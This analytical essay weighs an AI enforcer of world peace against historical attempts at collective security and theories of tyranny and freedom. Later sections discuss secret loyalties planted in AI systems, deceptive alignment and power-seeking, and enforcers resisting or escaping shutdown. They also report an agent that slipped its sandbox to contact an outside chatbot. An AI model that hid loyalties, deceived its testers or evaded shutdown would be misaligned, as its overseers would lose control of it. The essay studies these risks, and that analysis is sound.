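The federalists can make a good case from the years just before and after the Constitution. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the states for money and soldiers but could not make them provide either. When indebted farmers in Massachusetts took up arms in 1786, Congress failed to raise a force in time, and wealthy Bostonians paid for a militia instead. The Constitution let the federal government tax people and enforce its laws on them directly. In 1794 President Washington sent nearly 13,000 militiamen against a tax revolt in western Pennsylvania, and it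 collapsed almost without a fight. The population had changed very little in eight years, so the new institutions probably explain much of the difference.

But those institutions worked among people who already had a lot in common. FEE, an American libertarian foundation, rejects the comparison between the colonies and the world, citing John Jay, who co-wrote *The Federalist*. In 1787 Jay described Americans as one people with the same ancestors, language and religion, who had fought side by side in a long war. He was campaigning for the Constitution, and he exaggerated. Many Americans spoke German or Dutch, and nearly a fifth of the population was enslaved. Still, most free citizens could read the same newspapers, and the states already shared a Congress and a war debt. Niebuhr pointed out that the Constitution's aim of a "more perfect" union implied that a union already existed.

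The United States and China have no common language or legislature. They did fight on the same side in the Second World War, as did Britain and the Soviet Union, but a recent common war was evidently not enough to produce a federation. In 1945 the victors instead created the UN, with a veto for each of them.

The civil war, which killed at least 620,000 soldiers, is harder for the federalists to explain. In 1861 the federal army had about 16,000 men, so President Lincoln asked the states for 75,000 militiamen. Four more southern states seceded rather than send troops against the states that had already left. The federal government had been able to enforce its laws against farmers in Pennsylvania, but now it faced eleven states with their own governments and armies. Claude expected a world government to face the same situation.

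An AI enforcer would not have needed Lincoln's militiamen and might have prevented the fighting, but it would have been enforcing the bargain of 1787. That bargain required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and it stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Many northern officials and juries later refused to help return fugitives, whereas an AI that followed the founders' agreement would have helped return them.

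The precedent therefore supports a narrower claim than the night-watchman essay's argument requires. Better institutions can greatly strengthen enforcement among people who already have much in common. Rivals can also reach an agreement by postponing their worst dispute, but perfect enforcement would make it much harder to escape the terms of the postponement. The terms of an exception for Taiwan could be similarly hard to escape.

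### Commitments that states could already make

Readers of the night-watchman essay applied the political objection to an AI enforcer. The reader who thought that states could already bind themselves without AI compared the proposal to the United States acting as world policeman while promising to respect other nations' sovereignty. An AI might do better by judging impartially and carrying out its task without exploiting its power. But the reader doubted that a lack of impartial judges had been the main problem. States could already find judges with little stake in a dispute, but powerful states had rarely deferred to them. Another reader doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort.

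The record of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, mostly supports the doubters. Any state can agree in advance to let the Court hear legal disputes against it. Fewer than half of the UN's members do so, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. In 1986 the Court ruled against the United States for its support of rebels in Nicaragua. The American government rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

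States sometimes obey rulings against them, even over territory. Libya and Chad fought over the Aouzou Strip in the 1980s, then took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Libya withdrew after the Court ruled for Chad in 1994. But Libya had already lost the war, so it gave up less by obeying than a winning power would have.

The best answer to the objection is that an AI could be a better judge than any human. It would have no nationality or career to protect, and its makers could let every government test it. Rivals could give it the same dispute with the countries' names swapped and see whether its verdict changed. The essay suggests that in cases its rules did not cover, the AI could predict what an agreed panel of people would decide. It could also work out a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength, but relative strength changes over time, and a rising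 power would presumably care which year's was used.

An AI might also be less able to abuse its position. One reader noted that a human inspector searching for bioweapons cannot forget the other secrets they see, whereas operators could wipe an AI inspector's memory and release only its report on weapons. This would address the old Soviet complaint that inspection was a form of spying. The wipe would help only if governments could verify it, since, as another reader replied, they would have no reason to trust such a promise by default. That reader added that once wide searches became normal, somebody would be tempted to use them for other purposes.

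Some readers questioned whether the AI would be impartial. One thought it was not obvious that even a perfectly aligned and transparent AI could be fairer than an impartial human. Another pointed to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour well beyond that task. A watchman would therefore probably have values beyond peacekeeping, and governments might not trust it to be neutral.

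The case for restraint in office seems stronger than the case for impartial judgment. Great powers avoid courts partly because they suspect bias, but also because they might lose, and a state with a weak case has the most to fear from a perfectly fair judge.

AI could also work on the political obstacle directly. The night-watchman essay predicts that AI systems will help negotiators a lot in finding compromises. If governments fail to commit because they do not know what they want to commit to, a system that can compare thousands of possible settlements could be very useful. It would help much less when governments know exactly what they want and their aims conflict, such as when two of them want the same island.

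### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

If poor instruments caused the past failures, the record should show states reaching agreements and then failing to carry them out, and going further whenever better instruments appeared. If the causes were political, it should show states leaving usable instruments unused, and making new agreements after their relations changed even when the instruments stayed much the same.

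Rwanda fits the first explanation fairly well, because the Security Council had voted to act but then lacked the troops. The Congo in the early 1960s fits the second. The UN had thousands of soldiers there helping to hold the country together, but as Hoffmann noted, even the Security Council's resolution of November 1961 explicitly authorised force only to expel mercenaries from the breakaway province of Katanga. He took its caution as a sign of how hard it was to win support for anything more positive.

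Arms control is a clearer comparison. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspection on its territory for decades, then accepted it in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could have counted missiles at a base or watched a factory gate many years earlier. The larger change was that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted better relations with the West. This is close to what Hoffmann had predicted about timing, and good evidence that politics did more than technology to keep inspectors out.

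None of these cases involved anything as capable as an AI enforcer, so a better test would use AI on a small dispute. Two governments that reject the International Court's jurisdiction could examine an AI arbitrator together, then decide whether to let it settle their fishing disputes. If they agreed in advance to accept its rulings, distrust of human judges was probably a large part of the problem. If they found it fair but still insisted on the right to ignore it, Aron's diagnosis would look correct.

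## The view that an AI enforcer would make tyranny more likely and harder to end

Some critics worry more that states would agree to build an AI enforcer than that they would refuse. They expect an authority that nobody can defeat to eventually come under a tyrant's control, or to become tyrannical even without a tyrant in charge. They also think AI would remove most of the ways people have escaped from tyrants in the past.

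In "Toward Perpetual Peace" (1795), Kant preferred many separate states, despite the danger of war between them, to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He thought that laws weaken as a government's territory grows, so he expected a universal despotism to decay into anarchy. This was plausible when an order from Madrid took months to reach Manila and officials there could ignore it. An AI enforcer could watch every province at once and respond within minutes, so a despot who controlled it would not have the weakness Kant described.

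### Caplan on a world without rivals

Caplan argued in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that a world government could give totalitarian rule the permanence it has so far lacked. An extract on the economics website Econlib (2005) gives the reasoning. A totalitarian regime outlives its founders only if the next leaders still believe in it. It could protect their belief by cutting them off from foreign influence, but then the country would fall dangerously far behind its rivals. So it has to let some future leaders see the outside world, and some of them come home with doubts. Mikhail Gorbachev travelled in Western Europe as a rising party official in the 1970s, and later recalled that these trips shook his belief in the superiority of the Soviet system.

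Caplan saw movement towards world government as the main political danger, because a world government would have no rivals to fall behind. He saw any technology that helps a regime solve the problem of succession as the main technological danger. A world government with an AI enforcer would combine the two, because the enforcer would never need a successor.

In a later extract on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. He also argues that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could be preparing a worse one.

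A security-only authority would not be totalitarian to begin with, since it would leave schools, newspapers and elections alone, but it would make a lasting world tyranny easier to establish. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, points out that such a tyranny would require several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. That is a good reason for calm about the world as it is, but founding the authority would complete much of the first step in advance, lawfully and with its members' consent, and leave a would-be tyrant with only one institution to capture.

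### People who could refuse

The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that no government had ever ruled by violence alone. In a passage from her essay "On Violence", reproduced in Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she observed that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and a network of informers, who have to be willing to serve. The one possible exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased".

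In "Why Civil Resistance Works" (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. One of their main explanations is that the soldiers and police rulers depend on are more likely to change sides when they face unarmed people.

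One of their cases is the Philippines in February 1986, when a small group of officers rebelled against President Ferdinand Marcos and hundreds of thousands of civilians surrounded the rebels' camps to protect them. Marines with tanks did not force their way through the crowd, and a helicopter unit joined the rebels. Marcos fled the country four days after the revolt began.

A soldier's refusal does not always prevent a crackdown. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more on the night of 3 June. Soldiers may also change sides because they see that a regime is losing, so the figures probably overstate the effect of defection. Even so, a ruler with machines would still have them when the regime was losing.

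Human freedom to refuse can also do harm. In 1994, governments kept their troops at home and left people in Rwanda to die. Supporters of an AI enforcer might hope to prevent harmful refusals while preserving good ones by training it to reject only illegal orders. It could do this more reliably than human soldiers, who have often obeyed illegal orders because they feared punishment.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why such training may be difficult. In one of its scenarios, a military AI system learns to follow both the law and the head of state but isn't told clearly which comes first, so it obeys some illegal orders. Laws are often ambiguous, and a leader could use other AI systems to write a persuasive legal justification for a coup. Generals might also dislike machines that can overrule them. Armies now rely on human operators to judge whether orders are legal, and Forethought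 thinks a crisis could lead a government to deploy the machines before anyone had settled how they should handle such orders.

Civil servants can also refuse. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's concept of a "narrow corridor", in which a state is strong enough to keep order but not so strong that society cannot restrain it. They warn that AI could push countries out of the corridor by taking over decisions that officials now make at their own discretion. Officials can use that discretion to soften a bad law, for example by overlooking a harmless offence.

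Bullock and colleagues also worry about the opposite danger, that private groups with powerful AI could make a country ungovernable. Torres argues for a world authority on similar grounds. People who care about liberty therefore have to compare the risks of an AI enforcer with the risks of having nothing strong enough to stop such groups.

### Capture, bad mandates and machines with their own goals

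A few people could capture the enforcer and use it for themselves. It could also faithfully carry out a bad mandate, or turn out to have goals that nobody gave it. These dangers call for different safeguards, and solving one can leave the others just as serious.

Forethought mostly discusses capture within a single country. Today a plotter has to persuade soldiers to join a coup, and soldiers in established democracies rarely join, partly because they expect others to stay loyal. If machines do the soldiers' work and obey one person, the plotter has nobody to persuade. An AI system could be openly loyal to a leader or secretly loyal to someone. A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons or hack an army's robots.

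In Forethought's longest scenario, the head of an American government AI project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He tells them to build a hidden loyalty to him into their successors, and each generation passes it on to the next. The armed forces buy drones and tanks that contain it. When he falls out with the president over a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House. The story is only an illustration, but it suggests that someone could plant a decisive hidden loyalty years before a world authority received its enforcer and its inspectors started looking for backdoors.

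A plot to capture a world authority would probably be harder to start than a plot to capture a national army, because the United States and China would both be looking for signs of a secret loyalty in the AI, and each would have strong reason to expose the other. But the plot would be easier to finish. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, as long as the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If the states had disarmed, they would have no forces to intervene with.

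An AI enforcer could sustain tyranny without anyone plotting to misuse it if its mandate were bad. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia declared at Troppau that revolutions in other European states threatened the general peace and that they could use force to reverse them. Austrian troops put down a constitutional government in Naples the following year. Britain refused to support the policy, and the alliance never managed to apply it everywhere. Belgium won its independence in the 1830s partly because the great powers disagreed about whether to stop it. An AI enforcer with the same mandate would not have been held back by such disagreements and might have kept Europe's monarchs in power indefinitely.

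This is an example of lock-in, in which a state of affairs becomes almost impossible to change for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues explain that a digital institution could keep an exact record of its original goals by using the error correction that already protects computer files. If new ideas threatened to change how its AI systems understood those goals, a very cautious institution could prevent them from considering such ideas. In the extreme case, it might halt progress in philosophy or even technology. They add that people may need some of this stability for liberal democracy to survive. They also describe institutions that only the decisions of certain people could change. Such an enforcer could keep the peace for centuries and still accept a new mandate, but whoever had the right to change the mandate would hold enormous power.

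Goertzel thought an AI would have no reason to become greedy for power unless its designers gave it one. Research cited in Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) weakens this reassurance. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the best strategies for most goals tend to involve gaining and keeping power. This doesn't require greed, because more resources and options are useful for almost any goal, including preventing war. The theorem concerns ideal strategies, and real AI systems may behave differently. Rost also describes deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing and pursues another goal afterwards. An enforcer with this fault could pass every test before it was given weapons.

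A complete solution to alignment would remove this last danger but would not fix a bad mandate. It could also make capture more attractive, because a plotter could count on the machines to do exactly what they were told. This is a serious problem for the night-watchman plan, which relies on alignment.

### Whether a benevolent enforcer would still dominate

Even if the enforcer kept the peace for a century without abusing its power, the philosopher Philip Pettit's work suggests that people would still have lost some freedom. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power, even if that power is never used. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave still depends entirely on the master's goodwill and has to be careful not to lose it.

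Countries would be in a similar position if they had no effective way to challenge the enforcer. Many are already in that position, which weakens this objection. Small neighbours of a nuclear power, for example, depend to some degree on its restraint. The enforcer would free them from that neighbour and from each other, leaving them with one potential master instead of several.

National governments also protect people from each other by being stronger than any of them. Pettit argues that a government's coercion does not dominate its citizens if they share control over it equally. They can vote it out, take it to court or organise against it. So the objection to an AI enforcer depends on whether the countries it protects could control it in a comparable way. Rost thinks nobody yet knows what such control would mean when the system is far more capable than everyone trying to control it.

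### Rost's six tests

Rost imagines an authority much like a security-only authority with a superintelligent enforcer. It has a limited task, such as monitoring threats to human survival or checking that states comply with a treaty. National governments keep all their other powers. Humans can suspend or dissolve the authority, and they must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so any failures arise in a fairly favourable case.

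Rost then applies six tests, drawn mainly from political theory and AI safety research.

| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens understand and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can humans correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
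| Non-domination | Can the people under its authority effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Could everything else keep working if it failed? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

A structural failure comes from the gap in ability between the system and its overseers, so it would appear however engineers built the system. Independent courts that could enforce the limits of the mandate might fix the subsidiarity problem. Several AI systems that check each other might fix the lack of resilience, because the world would no longer depend on one machine.

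Rost sees no comparable fix for legitimacy or non-domination. Legitimacy is difficult because people might be unable to follow the system's reasoning even if they could read all of it. Rost distinguishes this from ordinary opacity, in which people lack the tools to see what a system is doing, and admits that engineers might solve the problem if it turned out to be only opacity.

Rost's most useful point is that safeguards can fail together. A central bank may reveal little about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint somebody else. The other checks keep working when one is weak. With a superintelligence, citizens seeking to understand its reasons, auditors judging its performance and governments contesting its decisions would all need to be able to assess it independently. If they lose that ability, legitimacy, accountability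 and non-domination fail at the same time. A treaty with ten safeguards could therefore offer little more protection than a treaty with one if all ten relied on the same inspectors.

Failing any one of Rost's six tests is enough to condemn a proposal, although Rost concedes that existing institutions don't pass them all perfectly. The Security Council would do badly on accountability, and countries without a veto could reasonably say that the permanent members dominate them. Failing the tests therefore doesn't prove that an AI enforcer would be worse than what exists now. Rost also considers the objection that a framework built on democratic theory was bound to reject rule by a superintelligence, and replies that the same tests give mixed results for human institutions, with central banks largely passing on accountability. The warning about shared weaknesses applies even if one rejects the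 democratic theory.

Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results. In security, everyone can see whether a war has broken out, but much of the enforcer's work would be preventive, which is harder to judge. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons, and the evidence has been disputed ever since. If an AI enforcer destroyed a laboratory and no epidemic followed, most people would have no way of knowing whether it had saved millions of lives or wrecked a vaccine plant.

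### Narrow mandates and expiry dates

Rost describes several ways a night watchman's mandate could grow, although its supporters would say the mandate is too narrow for it to become a general tyrant. Legislatures that saw how well the system kept the peace might vote to give it other work, one task at a time. It might exceed its powers in an emergency, with good results, and governments might then approve its actions. Many problems also have no clear boundary. For example, a system that prevents bioterrorism has an interest in ordinary medical research, and soon perhaps in how universities train biologists.

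The European Union has a procedure for resisting this kind of growth. If enough national parliaments object that a proposed law goes beyond what the Union needs to do, the European Commission has to review it. In 2012 twelve parliaments reached the threshold for the first time, over a proposal about the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew it. However, the Commission did not accept the parliaments' objection and could legally have gone ahead. It attributed the withdrawal to a lack of political support. A similar procedure for an AI enforcer would need to be binding, and the enforcer would have to respect it even when it could show that a wider mandate would save lives.

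Money could be another restraint. English kings often had to summon Parliament to raise taxes, and Parliament used this to win concessions. The founders of a world authority could keep similar control over its budget. *A night-watchman ASI* suggests that the watchman might instead earn its own resources in the world economy. That would protect it from a founder that stopped paying in order to cripple it, but would also deprive the founders of one of their few peaceful ways to restrain it.

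An expiry date seems safer because the enforcer's powers would lapse unless people renewed them, but the enforcer might ignore it. Rost compares the expiry date with the limit on dictators in the Roman Republic, who received emergency powers for up to six months. In the best-known case, in 458 BC, Cincinnatus defeated the enemy in sixteen days and resigned at once. The system worked while dictators had to return to a society that could punish them. Sulla, who had taken Rome with his own army, became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar later became dictator for life. An AI enforcer would be more like Sulla because it would hold the only army.

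Renewal can also become a habit. Every year for more than four decades, American presidents have renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Governments would find it much harder to let a world enforcer's mandate lapse, because they would be disarmed and afraid that their rivals would rearm first. They would have more of a real choice if they kept some forces in reserve, but then the enforcer would need to be stronger, and the world would be less disarmed.

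### Several enforcers instead of one

The night-watchman essay also suggests dividing the work among three AI systems. One would decide what to do, another would check that the decision fell within the mandate, and a third would carry it out. Forethought similarly recommends that national armies buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough of these systems to stage a coup.

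Dividing the enforcer into several systems would help most against capture, because a plotter would have to gain control of several systems at once. It would help less if the systems had a common origin. Forethought reports that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. If two of the enforcer's parts came from one company, both could have the same flaw or secret loyalty. Systems from different companies might still make the same mistakes, since developers use similar methods and data. The division also wouldn't protect anyone from a bad mandate, because the checking system would approve whatever the mandate allowed.

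The essay's separate American and Chinese enforcers would be more independent of each other. A president who took control of the American enforcer could not easily use it against Americans, because policing them would be the Chinese system's job. But Americans would then live under a machine built by a rival government that they could not vote out. India, which is outside the American alliance, would be under the American enforcer and would have no enforcer of its own to respond with. The two great powers would dominate other countries and check each other, but if they made a deal, nobody would check either of them.

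### Shutdown and sabotage

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction, replacement or shutdown by those entitled to order it. Rost finds it hard to see how a superintelligence could be kept corrigible. Designers could try to make it sincerely want to accept control, but that would require solving the alignment problem. They could build barriers that no amount of intelligence can get around, but nobody has demonstrated any for a system that capable. If they kept it too weak to resist them, it might also be too weak to restrain a great power. Rost leaves open that the system might choose to accept shutdown because it could govern better if people trusted it. That guarantee would last only until the system changed its mind.

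The enforcer would also have to defend itself. A government planning an invasion would try to disable it first, by hacking it, bribing its operators or forging an order. The night watchman's resistance to any shutdown outside the agreed procedure deals with forged orders, but valid ones are harder to handle. Suppose a founder with the right to shut down the enforcer does so an hour before sending its own army across a border. This valid order would be the first act of the war the enforcer exists to prevent. But if the enforcer could ignore valid orders whenever it suspected a bad motive, it would no longer be corrigible, and a misaligned one could always claim to have such a suspicion.

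Founders could reduce the problem by dividing the power to shut the enforcer down. Suppose five governments each hold a key. While the enforcer is working properly, each government has a 20% chance of wanting to turn it off for selfish reasons. If it goes wrong, each has a 70% chance of noticing and using its key. If the five decide independently, the chances of a selfish shutdown and of a needed one both depend heavily on how many keys the treaty requires.

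| Keys required | Chance of a selfish shutdown | Chance of stopping a faulty enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 99.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 84% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 17% |

The percentages are invented, but they show the trade-off. With a single key, every founder would in effect have a veto again. The night-watchman essay's consensus rule is closest to the bottom row, which protects very well against sabotage but very poorly against a faulty enforcer.

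Requiring three keys looks like a good compromise only if the governments judge independently, as the calculation assumes. If they all relied on the enforcer's sensors to detect a fault, they would tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, all five or none would notice the fault, and the chance of stopping the enforcer would be 70% under every rule. An enforcer that could deceive one government could then deceive them all. For shutdown to work, the founders would need their own sources of information, and perhaps their own AI systems to interpret it.

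The founders could also make a short pause easier than permanent retirement. Two keys might stop the enforcer for two days while the governments investigated. If the states had already disarmed, this would be fairly safe, because nobody could build an army in two days. Before disarmament, a pause would give an aggressor time to act, so the founders would be least free to use it in the early years, when they would know least about how the enforcer behaved.

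AI companies can already do a much easier version of this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes combining alignment with monitoring and sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit what a model can reach. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. This system covers the company's research infrastructure, where OpenAI controls the computers and can cut off the model from outside.

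Deciding to stop an AI can take much longer. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an incident on 20 September in which a research agent found a gap in its sandbox and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate 3 minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. Five governments with conflicting interests would probably take longer than one company dealing with its own model.

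OpenAI relies most on sandboxes during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, the model needs access to more systems, and the company has to rely more on its alignment. An AI enforcer would be the extreme case, because it could not do its job from inside a sandbox. Its copies would be scattered to protect it from attack, which would make it just as hard for its founders to turn off.

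Control Room also stops the models if Control Room itself fails. This is sensible in a laboratory, where an unnecessary stop wastes some time and money. If an AI enforcer worked the same way, an aggressor could disable it by attacking its control centre. Its designers could instead let it keep running when it lost contact with its overseers, but then the enforcer could escape their control just by breaking off contact.

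## Whether a world force failed for want of loyal soldiers

An AI enforcer is more certain to end the need for soldiers than to remove any of the other four obstacles. How much this would help depends on whether a lack of loyal soldiers stopped the earlier plans. The best evidence comes from 1946 to 1948, when the five permanent members of the Security Council tried to create the force provided for in the UN Charter. Their generals recorded in detail what they could and could not agree on, and they hardly mentioned the loyalty of the troops.

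### The army in the UN Charter

Articles 43 to 47 of the UN Charter deal with the force. Under Article 43, every member promises to supply "armed forces, assistance, and facilities, including rights of passage" when the Security Council calls for them. The Council was to negotiate special agreements with members on the number and type of troops, their readiness and their general location. Article 44 lets a country outside the Council take part in decisions about using its own troops. Under Article 45, members keep some air force units ready for urgent action. Articles 46 and 47 assign planning to the Council and a Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff. *The Security Council*, a chapter of the UN's first yearbook, explains that the committee would also direct the troops' strategy.

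Herschel Johnson, an American delegate, told the UN Security Council in June 1947 that the UN was "not a world government" and so could not have a standing army as a country does. He still thought that having members promise troops in advance was a great improvement on the League of Nations' system.

The committee's April 1947 report contained 41 draft articles on how the force would work. The United Nations' *Article 43*, a legal history of the provision, reproduces them with each country's position. The five delegations agreed on 25 articles and split on 14. The Soviet Union accepted the other two on condition that the others adopted its position on contributions.

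Under the agreed articles, national contingents would come under the Council's control once it called on them, but their own governments would appoint their commanders, and their own military law would still apply. The commanders could also talk directly to their governments "on all matters". The Council provisionally adopted these articles in June 1947 with little trouble. The great powers had not looked for soldiers who would put the UN first, because they had agreed that they did not want any.

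### What the generals disagreed about

The Soviet Union wanted the five powers to contribute equal numbers of land, sea and air units unless the UN Security Council approved exceptions. The other four preferred "comparable" contributions, so that one country could send mostly aircraft and another mostly infantry. At the Council's *Hundred and thirty-ninth meeting* (1947), the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko objected that comparable contributions would give some countries a dominant position, and that they might use the force for their own ends. His objection was reasonable because the United States had by far the strongest navy and long-range air force, so a force with comparable contributions would have needed American ships and bombers to reach most wars.

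The powers also proposed forces of very different sizes. The Harvard Crimson's *House Passes Legislation Enabling Hawaii To Form Constitution, Become the 49th State*, which also covers the UN, gives the estimates the Western powers submitted on 30 June 1947. The Soviet delegation wanted to settle the principles first and produced its figures later. Geib's *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping* (1974) gives those figures.

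| Country | Aircraft | Ground troops | Cruisers | Destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,800 | 20 divisions (about 300,000 men) | 15 | 84 |
| France | 1,275 | 16 divisions | 9 | 18–24 |
| Britain, with China agreeing | 1,200 | 8–12 divisions | 6 | 24 |
| Soviet Union | 900 | about 125,000 men | 5–6 | 24 |

The gap was probably the easiest part of the dispute to settle, though it looks large. By December 1947 the British Foreign Office thought this part of the work had come unusually close to agreement, while the general principles were still far from agreed.

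The powers disagreed more deeply over bases and rights of passage. Britain, China and the United States wanted every member to guarantee the force passage and the use of its available bases. The Soviet Union replied that the Charter did not mention bases, and it would grant passage only case by case. It wanted contingents to stay in their own countries when idle and to go home within 30 to 90 days of finishing an operation. The Western powers would say only "as soon as possible". Gromyko argued that governments would use this wording as a pretext to keep troops abroad indefinitely. The Soviet Union had itself kept troops in Iran past the agreed deadline the year before.

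The delegations even disagreed about supplies. They all accepted that each country should normally equip and transport its own contingent, but could not agree on what should happen when a country was unable to. According to Geib, the Soviet delegation feared that a country that dominated the Council might use the supply system to take advantage of others.

The Council could not settle the question of equal contributions and never reached the other disputed articles. It last discussed the subject on 15 July 1947. A year later Vasiliev (1948), the committee's Soviet chairman, told the Council in *Letter dated 2 July 1948* that the generals could go no further until the Council settled the principles. No country has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. Chesterman notes that the committee still meets, although it has had no formal agenda items since 1948.

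### Troops who would obey the wrong general

The American army was worried about who would command its soldiers, not about disobedience. Ridgway (1947), in *Proposed U.S. Contribution to the United Nations Security Forces*, a secret memorandum to the army's chief of staff, recommended sending a corps of 50,000 to 60,000 men, partly because a senior American general would command a corps. Ridgway warned that a smaller unit might come under a Russian, who would use it with "brutal disregard for the value of American lives". The public might then force Washington to bring the troops home, and the whole operation could collapse.

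Ridgway also wanted to keep the American share small. Once the Council had called up the corps, the United States could not use it elsewhere, even in its own emergency. China and France wanted the right to withdraw their troops in such a case, but Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States refused to write that right into the rules.

A machine force would have eased the fear of casualties but resolved little else. If in 1947 the United States had offered 3,800 pilotless aircraft and the Soviet Union several thousand self-driving tanks, Gromyko would still have objected to a UN air fleet that was mostly American. Stalin would still have disliked having American aircraft at a base in Norway, and Washington would still have had to count whatever it contributed as lost. Gromyko told the Council that the question of armed forces was "not so much a technical question as a political one", and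 the list of disputed articles supports him.

The Korean War is further evidence that governments can find soldiers when enough of them want to fight. In June 1950 the Council could recommend military help for South Korea because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. Sixteen countries sent combat troops, who served under an American commander without any Article 43 agreements. Korea is weaker evidence about wars in which the great powers have little at stake, such as Rwanda's, where the shortage of willing troops was decisive.

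### Volunteers without a national army

If divided loyalty was the problem, the UN could have recruited individuals instead of borrowing units. In 1948 Trygve Lie, the first secretary-general, suggested a UN guard of 1,000 to 5,000 men, recruited this way, to protect missions and supervise votes. According to Geib, the Soviet delegate Yakov Malik said that only the Security Council could create an armed force, and that Lie's guard would let Britain and the United States interfere in other countries. He added that Americans had made up most of the UN's guards in Palestine. Lie recalled that other governments also found an internationally recruited police force too radical. The UN got an unarmed field service that ran radios and vehicles instead.

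Clark and Sohn wanted a force at least forty times as large. In the 1960 edition of their book, they proposed a standing force of 200,000 to 600,000 full-time volunteers, with a partly trained reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. No country's nationals could make up more than 3% of the standing force, so it would need recruits from at least 34 countries. At full strength, it could include at most 18,000 Americans, about a third of the number in Ridgway's corps. Most recruits would come from smaller nations, as would all five members of the committee in charge of the force.

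The volunteers would have modern weapons but no chemical or biological ones. A separate UN agency would hold a nuclear reserve, which it could release only if somebody had used nuclear weapons or was about to. The force would start with equipment that the disarming countries no longer needed and later make its own in UN factories. Clark and Sohn evidently saw that loyal troops would not be enough, because a volunteer army that bought its ammunition from the great powers would depend on them almost as much as national contingents did.

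The volunteers might not have put a world body before their own country. Henry Dicks, a British psychiatrist who had studied German prisoners of war, took up this problem in "National Loyalty, Identity, and the International Soldier", an essay in the collection that Bloomfield edited in 1963. In 1948 the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz had concluded from research on German prisoners that most German soldiers kept fighting out of loyalty to the few men around them, and much less out of belief in Nazism. If they were right, good comrades and officers might be enough to keep Brazilian or Norwegian volunteers fighting for the UN, even if they felt little loyalty to the UN itself.

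The French Foreign Legion has recruited foreigners since 1831, and its men have often fought hard for a country that was not theirs. In April 1961, however, its First Parachute Regiment helped seize Algiers in a revolt against President Charles de Gaulle. The men followed their officers, who had turned against the government. De Gaulle survived because most of the French army did not join in, but a disarmed world would have no other army to stop a revolt. So volunteers might well have fought for a world body against their own countries, but it would have had less reason to trust their generals.

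### Fighting an industrial state

Thomas Schelling, an economist and leading theorist of nuclear deterrence, considered how a world force would deal with a large industrial country in a disarmed world in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963). He had little hope of finding an ideal strategy for the force, since it was hard enough to find one for the existing powers. Part of the difficulty is that a disarmed industrial country still has its factories and engineers. Schelling had argued in *Foreign Affairs* the year before that disarmed countries could rearm, and that a crisis might become a race to rearm first.

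The force could try to deter rearmament by threatening to bomb the country. Carrying out the threat would kill people who had no part in the decision, so a government might doubt that a peacekeeping body would do it. The force could bomb the arms factories as soon as they opened, but it would have to find them, and the government that built them would still be in office. It could also invade. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later estimated that keeping order in a hostile country can take 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. The United States of 1960, with 180 million people, would require 3.6 million soldiers at that rate. Clark and Sohn's force would have had 1.8 million, including all its reservists.

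Planning would also be awkward. Schelling observed that NATO could not acknowledge or plan for some contingencies because they were too sensitive. A world force would have to plan for war against its own most powerful members while they sat on its council and funded it. An AI enforcer could prepare such plans without a staff officer leaking them to his government, but its founders would probably demand to see them.

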